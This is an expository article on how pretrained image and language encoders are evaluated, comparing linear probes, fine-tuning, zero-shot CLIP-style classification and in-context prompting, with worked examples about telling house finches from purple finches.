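# From probing and fine-tuning to zero-shot and prompt-based evaluation of foundation models

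## What does it mean to evaluate a model's representation?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a representation, and uses it to compute an answer. Evaluating a network's representations means measuring how good they are. Usually the network is one that a single group has trained on a very large dataset and that many other people will use for their own tasks. Some researchers train a small classifier on the representations, and others retrain the whole network on a new task. From about 2020, it became common to skip this extra training, describe the task to the network in words, and score its answers.

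Most of the networks concerned are foundation models. The Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced that term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for models, such as BERT and GPT-3, that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of later tasks. The first, general round of training, called pretraining, usually needs no human labels because the training targets come from the data itself. For example, a network can be trained to predict the next word of a text. The center also argued for examining foundation models closely because every system adapted from one inherits its defects.

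### From a photograph to a vector

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a representation. For example, it might take in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as about 150,000 numbers and output a much shorter list. In between, the numbers pass through a chain of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous layer's output. In their textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) write the features entering layer ℓ as z^ℓ, so that z^(ℓ+1) = f^ℓ(z^ℓ), where f^ℓ is the computation that layer performs. Each layer contains numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training.

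The list of numbers that a layer outputs is called a feature vector, a representation, or features. Its length depends on the model. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a study of how to train image and text encoders together, takes 768 numbers per photograph from an image encoder of a common size. In the largest GPT-3 model, each of the 96 layers outputs 12,288 numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one).

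Each layer represents the same input differently, so a score means little without knowing which layer it comes from. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued that deeper layers can hold progressively more abstract features. For a photograph of a bird, a layer near the input might mainly represent edges and patches of colour, while a later one might represent something closer to "small red songbird".

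### Why a representation has no answer key

A classifier's prediction can be checked against a label, such as whether a photograph shows a purple finch. When an encoder turns that photograph into 768 numbers, there are no correct values to check them against, and not even an expert could supply them. Rotating all of an encoder's output vectors together changes nearly every number but preserves the distances and angles between photographs. Any weighted sum of the features that told two species apart before the rotation has a counterpart that does so equally well afterwards, because (Qw)·(Qz) = w·z for any rotation Q, weights w and feature vector z. No single vector is therefore right or wrong, and an arrangement of many vectors is better or worse only for a particular use.

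Researchers judge a representation by what they can do with it. Bengio and colleagues wrote that a good representation is, among other things, useful as input to a supervised predictor (one trained on labelled examples). They also listed the proper objective for learning representations as an open question. A later review, *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020), also found no straightforward objective to measure. It added that judging a representation by later tasks assumes we know what those tasks will be, and that a representation that is good for one task can conflict with another.

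Even for a fixed task, the ranking of two representations can depend on how much labelled data the evaluator has. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) illustrates this with a representation that consists only of noisy labels. Suppose it is a guess at a bird's species that is right 90% of the time. A handful of labelled photographs is enough to learn how to use it, but adding more can't raise accuracy above 90%. Suppose a second representation keeps every detail of the plumage, but in a tangled form that is useless with ten labelled photographs and nearly perfect with ten thousand. The noisy guess is then the better representation with ten photographs and the worse one with ten thousand. The paper argues that the best representation is the one from which a predictor can be learned most efficiently, which is a defensible criterion but not the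 only possible one.

### One task, four tests

House finches and purple finches are North American songbirds. The males of both are reddish, and birdwatchers often confuse them. Suppose someone wants to know how well a pretrained model's features distinguish the two species. Every evaluation method requires some labelled photographs to check the answers against, but the methods differ in what else they require.

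For a linear probe, the evaluator runs labelled training photographs through the encoder, stores the vector z for each, and fits a linear classifier to the vectors and their labels. The classifier multiplies each number in z by a weight, sums the results and adds an offset to get a score, s = w·z + b. A positive score means purple finch and a negative one house finch, so the boundary between the two species in the space of vectors is flat. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, turns s into a probability of purple finch, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the training photographs get high probabilities for their correct species. With 768 features, the probe has 769 adjustable numbers.

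The encoder's weights are frozen, meaning they stay as pretraining left them, and the vectors it produces are called frozen features. The probe's decision boundary is learned from labelled examples, and evaluators differ in how many they use. Xiao, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MIEB*, a benchmark of 130 tasks for image encoders, train their probes on 16 labelled images per class by default. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used all 42,283 training photographs available for their probes on Birdsnap, a dataset of 500 bird species.

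Fine-tuning starts from the same labelled finches and usually the same small classifier on top, but training also changes the encoder's many millions of weights. In *FEET*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, Lee, Lee and Chiang (2024) define fine-tuning as finding values for all the model's parameters that minimise error on the task's dataset. The labels again supply the decision rule, but now they also change the features. A photograph of a finch has a different vector after fine-tuning, so the score measures the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Fine-tuning often needs a lot of labelled data. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the typical requirement for language tasks at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

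Zero-shot evaluation uses no labelled training photographs; the evaluator describes the task in words instead. This is possible with, for example, a CLIP-style model, named after the system that Radford and colleagues built at OpenAI. Such a model has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. The evaluator types "a photo of a house finch" and "a photo of a purple finch", and each test photograph is assigned to the species whose text vector is closer to the photograph's vector. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the system, explains the procedure with dogs and cats, and points out that the text encoder's output is a linear classifier of the image features. The classification rule therefore has the same form as a probe's, but it comes from the species names and what the text encoder learned about them in pretraining.

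The "zero" in zero-shot refers only to the labelled examples supplied for the test. A model tested on identifying birds may have seen many captioned photographs of them during pretraining. Radford and colleagues trained the same small CLIP model on two image collections of equal size and tested both versions zero-shot on Birdsnap, a bird identification dataset. The version trained on YFCC100M, a public photo collection, identified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 4.5% for the version trained on a sample of OpenAI's own web data. They guessed that YFCC100M contains more photographs of birds because birds are a popular subject with photographers.

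The remaining test, in-context evaluation, puts a few solved examples into the prompt, the input a language model continues. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way on text alone. For the finches, the evaluator needs a vision-language model, a language model that takes images as input and answers in text. The prompt might contain a photograph followed by "house finch", another followed by "purple finch", a few more such pairs, and then a new photograph with no answer. The model's continuation is its answer. The evaluator changes no weights and fits no classifier. The decision rule arises inside the model as it processes the prompt, and a different prompt can produce a different rule. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model in this situation learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from pretraining. If it only recognises the task, the photographs in the prompt mostly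 serve to identify it.

| Test | What training changes | Labelled finches supplied, apart from those used for marking | Where the decision rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A small classifier; the encoder stays frozen | From one per species to a whole dataset | The labels, through training |
| Fine-tuning | The encoder and the classifier | Usually many | The labels, through training |
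| Zero-shot | Nothing | None, only the species names | The pretrained model, given the names |
| In-context | Nothing | A few, inside the prompt | The pretrained model, given the prompt |

### Shots, and other words with several meanings

From here on, a shot is one labelled example per class, whether it trains a probe or appears in a prompt. The finch task has two species, so sixteen shots are 32 photographs. Not all papers count this way. Brown and colleagues count all the solved examples in a prompt, typically 10 to 100 because that was how many fitted into GPT-3's input. They would call a prompt with five finches of each species "ten-shot", while the per-class count makes it five-shot.

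Reports also compare scores obtained with different numbers of shots. Lee and colleagues reproduce a comparison of commercial language models on grade-school mathematics in which one row gives a zero-shot score for Claude 3 Opus, a five-shot score for GPT-4 and an eleven-shot score for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suspect cherry-picking. Whatever the motive, a reader cannot tell from that row how much of any difference in scores comes from the models.

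"Zero-shot" is used even less consistently. In computer vision it used to mean recognising categories of object absent from the training data, but Radford and colleagues deliberately widened it to cover whole datasets the model had not trained on. Xiao and colleagues also count linear probing as zero-shot, because the probe leaves the encoder's features unchanged. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats zero-shot testing of language models as a form of in-context learning, which it equates with prompting. Here we use the terms more narrowly. Zero-shot means no labelled examples at all, and in-context means at least one solved example in the prompt. Prompting refers to either method when the evaluation is done through text.

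### When the tests disagree

The choice of test matters because different tests can give the same model very different scores. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model scored 76.2% zero-shot and 85.4% with a linear probe on its features. The gap was larger for the small CLIP model that identified 4.5% of Birdsnap photographs from the species names. With a probe it reached 35.3%, where guessing among 500 species would get 0.2%. The probe result suggests that the model's features carry a good deal of information about species, even though the zero-shot score alone would make it look nearly useless for birds.

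Better encoders have narrowed the gap between zero-shot and probe accuracy but not closed it. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, averaged accuracy over 11 image datasets. A mid-sized version of the original CLIP scored 65.3% zero-shot and 81.4% with a probe trained on both 16 shots and the class names. PE-Core-L, a larger and much newer encoder, scored 83.8% and 91.4%. They also tested DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions. It has no text encoder to turn class names into a classifier, so it can't be tested zero-shot, but an ordinary 16-shot probe on its features averaged 86.2%.

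The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Xiao and colleagues compared two models built on vision-language models, E5-V and Voyage-multimodal-3. E5-V scored higher on linear probing (74.5 to 71.3) but lower on zero-shot classification (50.0 to 58.2), although the two sets of tasks largely overlap. These scores don't show that either model has the better representation of images overall.

A gap like this could have several explanations. The features may separate the finches cleanly while the text encoder puts "purple finch" in the wrong place. Thousands of labelled photographs may have let the probe learn a distinction that the model itself never uses. Or the evaluator may have worded the prompt poorly, and a better wording would have closed much of the gap. Each explanation would lead to a different conclusion about the model, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which is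 right. Interpreting the disagreement requires knowing what each test measured.

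## What do linear probes and fine-tuning measure?

A linear probe measures how well flat boundaries separate the classes in a model's frozen features. Fine-tuning measures how good a classifier you can get by training all the weights, starting from their pretrained values. The two scores are correlated across many models, but they rank some important models in opposite orders.

### The probe protocol

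An evaluator first decides where in the network to take the features. Many recent image encoders are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches. Each layer computes one vector per patch and usually one extra vector, the class token, that summarizes the whole image. A standard probe needs a single vector per image, so the evaluator either uses the class token or averages the patch vectors. This step, called pooling, can affect accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022), averaging the patch vectors instead of using the class token raised the fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy of one small encoder from 73.7% to 76.8%.

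In the simplest version of the protocol, the frozen encoder has to process each photograph only once, which makes the probe cheap to train. The probe has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each class k, and it gives a photograph with features z the probability

p(k | z) = exp(w_k·z + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·z + b_j)

of belonging to class k. Training minimises the loss

L(W, b) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | z_i) + λ‖W‖²

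over n training photographs, where y_i is the correct class of photograph i and W contains all the weights. The first term is large when the probe gives the correct classes low probabilities. The second term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights so that the probe is less likely to fit accidents of a small training set. With two classes, this amounts to the logistic regression that separated the finches.

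The evaluator has to choose λ without looking at the test photographs. Radford and colleagues set aside a validation set for this and searched between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶. They started with seven widely spaced values and narrowed the search around the best one. Then they trained the final probe on the training and validation photographs together and reported its score on the test set.

Fine-tuning usually minimises the same kind of loss as probing, but over the encoder's weights as well, which makes the score harder to reproduce. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) points out that the probe's loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Fine-tuning has no such guarantee, and its result depends on the learning rate, the length of training and many other settings.

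Probes need some tuning too, especially when labels are scarce. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) trains probes on 1,000 images per task and tests 121 combinations of learning rate and regularisation strength for each type of probe. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that regularisation generally hurt the probe on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, and sets its strength to zero.

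Some evaluators replace the linear classifier with a nearest-neighbour test, which trains nothing and gives each test photograph the most common label among the training vectors closest to it. Others use an attentive probe, which learns which patches to weight most heavily before it classifies the image. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues, 2025) trains a small transformer on the patch vectors from every layer of one or more frozen encoders. This transformer has 1.7 million parameters, whereas a linear classifier for 100 classes on all the patch vectors of one common encoder would need more than 181 million. When a classifier can compute more for itself, it is harder to tell how much of the score comes from the encoder, so probes need controls.

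### How trained classifiers became a benchmark

Researchers had trained classifiers on frozen image features for years before Alain and Bengio called such classifiers probes. The two wanted to understand what happens inside a network, and compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. They attached probes to a series of layers in ResNet-50, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99% on the input to 31% at the deepest layer probed.

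This improvement comes from later layers making the information easier for a linear classifier to use. They can't add information, because if a layer computes Z from Y, and Y came from the input X, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does: I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody could find the lion in it quickly. A probe score therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information, and a low score doesn't show that the information is missing. Nor does a high score show that training put it there, since in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

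Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, used the same tool to compare whole models. They took 16 networks trained on ImageNet labels and tested each on 12 other image datasets, once with logistic regression on frozen features and once with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning performed better in 179 of the 192 network-dataset pairs. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on the other datasets, with correlations of 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 for fine-tuning.

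However, Kornblith and colleagues found the correlation for frozen features only after they retrained all the networks with the same settings. Among the publicly released versions, it was low and not statistically significant. They traced the problem to four training choices, including the common regularisation methods label smoothing and dropout. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they changed the average probe score by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Their effect after fine-tuning was small, so a probe score can depend heavily on a pretraining detail that matters little for fine-tuning.

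A year later, *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver et al., 2019) widened the range of tests to 19 tasks. These include classifying satellite images, detecting disease in medical scans and counting objects, mostly with 1,000 labelled examples per task. The benchmark, VTAB, allows any method of adaptation. Zhai and colleagues used fine-tuning to compare 18 training methods because it tends to perform best, and reported that a linear classifier led to different conclusions.

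Probes meanwhile became the usual test for self-supervised image encoders, which learn from photographs without labels. Two influential methods, SimCLR and MoCo, use contrastive training, which pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of the same photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs. An encoder trained this way has no classifier, so researchers added a linear one. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced MoCo v3, describes this as common practice. It also shows that the ranking of training methods depends on the network. With ResNet-50, another method, BYOL, had the best probe score (74.3%, against 73.8% for MoCo v3 and 70.4% for SimCLR). With a vision transformer, MoCo v3 led with 76.5%, and BYOL and SimCLR tied at 73.9%.

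Language researchers mostly chose fine-tuning over linear probes. In 2018, ELMo supplied features from a pretrained language model to a separate network built for each task. Later that year, GPT-1 added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole model. BERT could be used either way, but its main results came from fine-tuning, which became the standard. He et al. (2021) remarked that language researchers seldom used linear evaluation to compare pretraining methods. Researchers still used probes, but mainly to study what individual layers encode.

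### Masked autoencoders against contrastive models

The standard example of linear probing and fine-tuning disagreeing is the masked autoencoder (MAE). Kaiming He and colleagues hide 75% of a photograph's patches and train an encoder and a smaller network, the decoder, to reconstruct the missing pixels. They discard the decoder after pretraining.

The table compares MAE with three other self-supervised methods on ImageNet, using scores from He and colleagues and from *Stare at What You See* (2022). BEiT, like MAE, is a masked model, but it predicts codes for the hidden patches instead of pixels. DINO and MoCo v3 train on several altered views of each photograph. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers with 86 million and 304 million weights.

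| Pretraining | Encoder | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ViT-B | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| MoCo v3 | ViT-B | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| MAE | ViT-B | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| BEiT | ViT-B | 56.7% | 83.2% |
| None | ViT-B | – | 82.3% |
| MoCo v3 | ViT-L | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| MAE | ViT-L | 75.8% | 85.9% |
| BEiT | ViT-L | 52.1% | 85.2% |
| None | ViT-L | – | 82.6% |

With the larger encoder, MoCo v3 scores 1.8 points higher than MAE on the probe but 1.8 points lower after fine-tuning. The reversal is larger for BEiT, which scores 25.5 points below MoCo v3 on the probe but 1.1 points above it after fine-tuning.

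ImageNet has so many labels that a ViT-B reaches 82.3% without pretraining, and pretraining adds only 0.5 to 1.3 points. Most of a fine-tuned ImageNet score therefore reflects the network's design and the labels. The reversal is more convincing for ViT-L, where pretraining with MAE adds 3.3 points.

Features can do badly under a linear probe but well after fine-tuning if they contain the necessary information in a form that a linear boundary cannot use. Suppose an encoder describes each finch with a pair of numbers z, each either +1 or −1. The bird is a purple finch if the numbers are equal and a house finch if they differ, so the features determine the species. A linear probe would need the score w·z + b to be positive for purple finches and negative for house finches. The scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. The scores at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) also add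 up to 2b, so b would have to be negative, which means no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. But if fine-tuning changes one layer so that it outputs the product of the two numbers, a single threshold separates the species.

He and colleagues tested whether something like this was happening by gradually unfreezing the encoder, a ViT-L with 24 blocks of layers. For an MAE with shorter pretraining than the one in the table, training just the last block along with the classifier raised accuracy from the probe's 73.5% to 81.0%. MoCo v3 scored lower than MAE whenever at least one block was trainable, and the gap was 2.6 points with four blocks. *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) reports a similar reversal for a hybrid of the two approaches, which lost to MoCo v3 on the probe but beat it by 3.8 points with one trainable block. Some of these gains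 must be new learning from ImageNet's labels. But MoCo v3 had the same labels and the same trainable blocks, so the difference between the models more likely comes from what they learned in pretraining.

MAE's weakness on probes is partly due to its decoder. When He and colleagues increased the decoder's depth from one block to eight, the probe score rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy barely changed, from 84.8% to 84.9%. They attribute this to the encoder's last layers, which specialise in reconstructing pixels when the decoder is shallow, making their output less useful for recognition. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers to the new task, but a probe uses them unchanged.

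Masking itself doesn't seem to be the cause. *Stare at What You See* reports probe scores of 79.9% for its own ViT-B, which trains on masked photographs without reconstructing them, and 80.1% for BEiT v2, both higher than DINO's.

### Can fine-tuning hide a failure of pretraining?

Radford and colleagues chose linear probes over fine-tuning to evaluate CLIP, although they accepted that fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy. They wanted to develop pretraining that works for many tasks. Fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset, so it can compensate for a failure to learn general features during pretraining, and thereby hide it. A linear classifier is too inflexible to do much of this, so its results are more useful for improving the pretraining. It also has the same form as CLIP's zero-shot classifier, so the two scores are easy to compare.

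Their other reason was practical. Comparing 66 models on 27 datasets already meant tuning 1,782 evaluations, and fine-tuning has many more settings to get right. The recipe that He and colleagues used, for instance, includes learning rates that differ by layer and several kinds of image distortion and regularisation. If one model gets a better-suited recipe than another, the comparison is unfair, and searching for a good recipe 1,782 times would take a great deal of computation.

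Even with linear probes, the choice of datasets can change which model scores higher. Radford and colleagues compared SimCLRv2, a self-supervised model, with BiT-M, a supervised one. SimCLRv2 had the lower average probe score on the 12 datasets of Kornblith and colleagues, but the higher average on Radford and colleagues' own 27 datasets.

The main objection to their argument is that many people who download a pretrained model will fine-tune it, and they may pick the wrong one if they choose by probe score. Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L encoders to find objects in photographs, and MAE scored 53.3 on the standard precision measure, compared with 49.3 for MoCo v3, even though MoCo v3 had the better probe score. They also object that linear probing ignores strong non-linear features, which deep networks are good at learning.

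Whether probing or fine-tuning is the better measure depends on how the model will be used. Fine-tuned scores on similar tasks are more informative for someone who has plenty of labels and can retrain the model. For someone who wants to compute features once and reuse them, a linear probe is closer to the actual use. Both are biased measures of what pretraining achieved, because the probe misses information that isn't linearly accessible and fine-tuning adds information from the new labels.

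### How fine-tuning distorts features

Fine-tuning can also damage good features, and an ordinary test set may not reveal the damage. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten datasets that include test images unlike the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs. On test images like those in training, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On the other images, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%.

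Kumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified model, v·Bx, where the matrix B turns an input x into features and v is the classifier. Fine-tuning changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to all of these inputs, the gradient along u is zero, so the features Bu don't change. Meanwhile, v adjusts to the changed features of the training examples and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

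A small example shows the effect. Suppose each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, z = x₁ + x₂. The classifier is a single weight v that starts at 0, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. A linear probe keeps z fixed and learns v = 1, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning by small steps increases both v and the feature's weight on x₁ until their product is 1, when v is about 0.79 and the weight on x₁ is about 1.27. The weight on x₂ stays at 1, so the fine-tuned model computes x₁ + 0.79x₂. It makes no errors on inputs like the training examples, but underestimates the contribution of x₂ by 21%.

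If this explanation is right, training a linear probe first and starting fine-tuning from there should help. In the calculation above, v would then start at 1, so the error would be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing. In the experiments, this two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar kinds of images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

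Fine-tuning doesn't always do this damage. It did better than probing on unfamiliar images when the pretrained features were poorer, or when the new images differed little from the training set. Fine-tuning can hide the failures of pretraining, but when the features are good and the test images differ a lot from the training set, a fine-tuned score can also make the pretrained model look worse than it was.

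### Which layer to probe

A model's most useful features may be in earlier layers if it was pretrained on something other than the task being probed. Alain and Bengio's scores improved almost steadily with depth, which suggests probing the last layer, but they probed ResNet-50 for the same ImageNet classes it had learned to predict.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested text features from every layer of several language models, including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average improvements between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the pretraining objective, which for many of these models is predicting the next word. Kaiming He and colleagues gave much the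 same explanation for MAE, suggesting that its last layers specialise in reconstructing pixels.

Because scores are noisy, the highest of 20 or 30 layer scores will usually exceed the score of any one layer chosen in advance, just by chance. Chance alone would not explain why the best layers cluster near the middle in such different models. But the size of the benefit is only trustworthy if the evaluator selects the layer on validation data, as with λ.

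The best layer to probe depends on the task. Ramtoula and colleagues probed all 12 layers of five pretrained vision transformers, including CLIP, MAE and DINOv2, on two VTAB tasks, reading house numbers and estimating the distance of objects. Both the best model and the best layer varied with the task, and sometimes an intermediate layer did best. A low score from the last layer may therefore reflect the choice of layer.

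### Probes on current encoders

Linear probes are still routinely used to report on new image encoders. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a family of self-supervised encoders, the largest with 7 billion weights, and emphasises that they achieve state-of-the-art results without fine-tuning. Only the largest came with a ready-made ImageNet classifier. *CanViT* (2026) therefore trained linear probes for five smaller versions on stored features, and matched or exceeded the developers' reported accuracies. Bensaid and colleagues also used 16-shot probes for DINOv3 and for PE-Core-L, which belongs to Meta's Perception Encoder family. Fine-tuning is still used too. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of medical ultrasound images, tests DINOv3 with both linear probes and fine-tuning.

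Frozen encoders are also more common in applications than they were when He and colleagues criticised probes, which weakens the objection that everyone fine-tunes. Many vision-language models, for example, pass the output of a frozen image encoder to a language model. But they use the vectors of all the patches, whereas the usual probe uses one pooled vector. *LeVLJEPA* shows that this difference can matter a lot. Its encoder performed about as well as two contrastive encoders under linear probing, but better at labelling image regions and at supplying a language model with features for answering questions about images.

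## How does a CLIP-style model classify images without training examples?

A CLIP-style model uses one encoder to turn an image into a vector and another to turn each class name into a vector, then picks the class name whose vector is closest to the image's. Its accuracy depends on what the encoders learned from captioned images and on how the evaluator words the class names.

### Training on captioned images

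For the original CLIP, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, taken mostly from English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase so that common subjects didn't dominate the dataset.

CLIP's developers first trained a network to write each image's caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words the caption contained. People write very different things about similar pictures, so the exact words are hard to predict. Picking the right caption from a large set is easier, and switching to that task made training four times more efficient than predicting the caption's words.

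The new task is a form of the contrastive training that SimCLR and MoCo use, with a caption in place of the second altered copy of the photograph. At each step the model receives a batch of N pairs (32,768 for CLIP), and its two encoders compute a vector for each image and each caption. A matrix at the end of each encoder gives all the vectors the same number of dimensions, and the model then divides each vector by its own length. Call the results z_i for image i and t_j for caption j. Because both have length 1, their dot product z_i·t_j is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training minimises

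L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(z_i·t_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i·t_j/τ) ) + log( exp(z_i·t_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j·t_i/τ) ) ].

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image i, out of all N captions. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i, out of all N images. The temperature τ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights. A given difference in cosine affects these probabilities more when τ is smaller.

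Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*, explain why success at this task carries over to classification. They assume that an image and its caption share only a topic, such as "stop sign", and are otherwise unrelated. Let f(x, y) be the similarity the model computes for image x and caption y. Take one caption y_k for every topic k, and let y* be the one for the image's own topic. If the topics are distinct enough, a model whose loss is close to the minimum satisfies

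E[ log Σ_k exp((f(x, y_k) − f(x, y*))/τ) ] ≤ ε′

for a small ε′. This limits the error rate. The right caption contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, and any wrong caption that scores at least as high contributes 1 or more. Every misclassified image therefore makes the logarithm at least log 2, about 0.69. The logarithm is never negative, so the share of misclassified images is at most ε′/0.69.

The proof covers only topics that occur in the training pairs, and only prompts that resemble captions. Chen and colleagues also point out a flaw in the training task. If a batch contains two photographs of stop signs, the loss penalises the model for matching either photograph with the other's caption, even though both captions may fit both photographs.

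### Turning class names into a classifier

To classify a photograph of a bird, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Put each class name into a template, such as "a photo of a {name}".
2. Run each sentence through the text encoder and divide the resulting vector by its length.
3. Run the photograph through the image encoder and divide its vector by its length.
4. Compute the cosine between the photograph's vector and each text vector.
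5. Divide the cosines by τ.
6. Apply the softmax function, exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), which turns the scores s into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the vectors had only three numbers each, and the photograph's was (2, 3, 6). Its length is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7, so dividing the vector by 7 gives (2/7, 3/7, 6/7). The table shows invented text vectors for three species, each with length 3 before the division.

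| Class | Text vector | Divided by its length | Cosine with the photograph | Probability at τ = 0.07 | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House finch | (2, 1, 2) | (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 19/21 ≈ 0.905 | 33.6% | 0.8% |
| Purple finch | (1, 2, 2) | (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 | 66.4% | 99.2% |
| Cardinal | (2, 2, −1) | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 4/21 ≈ 0.190 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The predicted class is "purple finch". Radford and colleagues started CLIP's training with the temperature τ at 0.07 and kept it from falling below 0.01. The temperature changes the model's confidence but not which class scores highest, so an evaluator who needs only the accuracy can stop after the fourth step.

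The probability of class k for a photograph with normalised vector z is

p(k | z) = exp(t_k·z/τ) / Σ_j exp(t_j·z/τ).

This is the linear probe's formula with weights w_k = t_k/τ and offsets b_k = 0. The zero-shot classifier is therefore a logistic regression classifier with normalised inputs, normalised weights and no bias. The text encoder computes the weights once for each set of class names. An image encoder trained without captions has no text encoder to supply these weights, unless someone trains one to match it afterwards.

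In the example, the model chooses house finch over purple finch when (t_house − t_purple)·z is positive. The difference between the two text vectors is (1/3, −1/3, 0), so the choice depends only on the first two features. The model classifies the bird as a purple finch because its second feature is larger than its first. If the text encoder had placed either name slightly differently, the boundary between the species would have had a different angle. A probe could correct a badly placed boundary using labelled finches, but a zero-shot classifier can't. Without offsets, it also can't adjust for one species being much more common than the other.

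### What the test was meant to measure

Radford and colleagues wanted to use zero-shot tests to measure task learning, or whether a model has learned to perform tasks during pretraining. Most research on unsupervised learning looked only at the quality of the representation. Radford and colleagues took their approach from earlier work on language models. GPT-1's zero-shot performance improved steadily during pretraining, and the work on GPT-2 then concentrated on zero-shot tests.

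"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, uses zero-shot classification to measure task learning, but acknowledges that some image datasets suit this aim better than others. Reading house numbers from street photographs is a real task, while CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, exists mainly to compare classifiers. The paper suggests that a zero-shot score on a dataset like CIFAR-10 measures how well CLIP copes with a new kind of image more than it measures task learning.

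The closest precursor was Visual N-Grams, which Ang Li and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory introduced in 2016. They trained a network on the text accompanying 30 million Flickr photographs, using a dictionary of 142,806 phrases of one to five words. To classify a new photograph, the system computed the probability of each class name and chose the highest. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 11.5%, compared with 76.2% for the best CLIP model.

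Much of that difference comes from scale. CLIP had ten times as much training data, used nearly 100 times as much computation per prediction and probably used over 1,000 times as much in training. But when Radford and colleagues trained a small CLIP model on the same Flickr collection, it matched the 11.5% within a day of training on one graphics processor, so scale doesn't explain the whole difference.

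OpenAI also argued for zero-shot tests on the grounds that a model trained on a benchmark can score well by relying on patterns specific to that benchmark. Training a linear probe on ImageNet's labels raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but did not improve its average accuracy on seven other datasets with similar classes, which included sketches and objects in unusual positions. OpenAI concluded that zero-shot scores are more representative of performance in real use. That conclusion is weaker if CLIP's pretraining data already contained many images like those in the seven datasets.

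### Zero-shot scores in 2021

When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, its zero-shot classifier was about as good as a supervised linear probe on older ResNet-50 features. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP did better on 16 of 27 datasets. It led by more than 20 percentage points on car models and dishes of food, but trailed by more than 10 on flower species and aircraft variants. It also led by 14.5 points on recognising actions in one video dataset. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because captions contain verbs, while the ImageNet labels used to train ResNet-50 are nouns.

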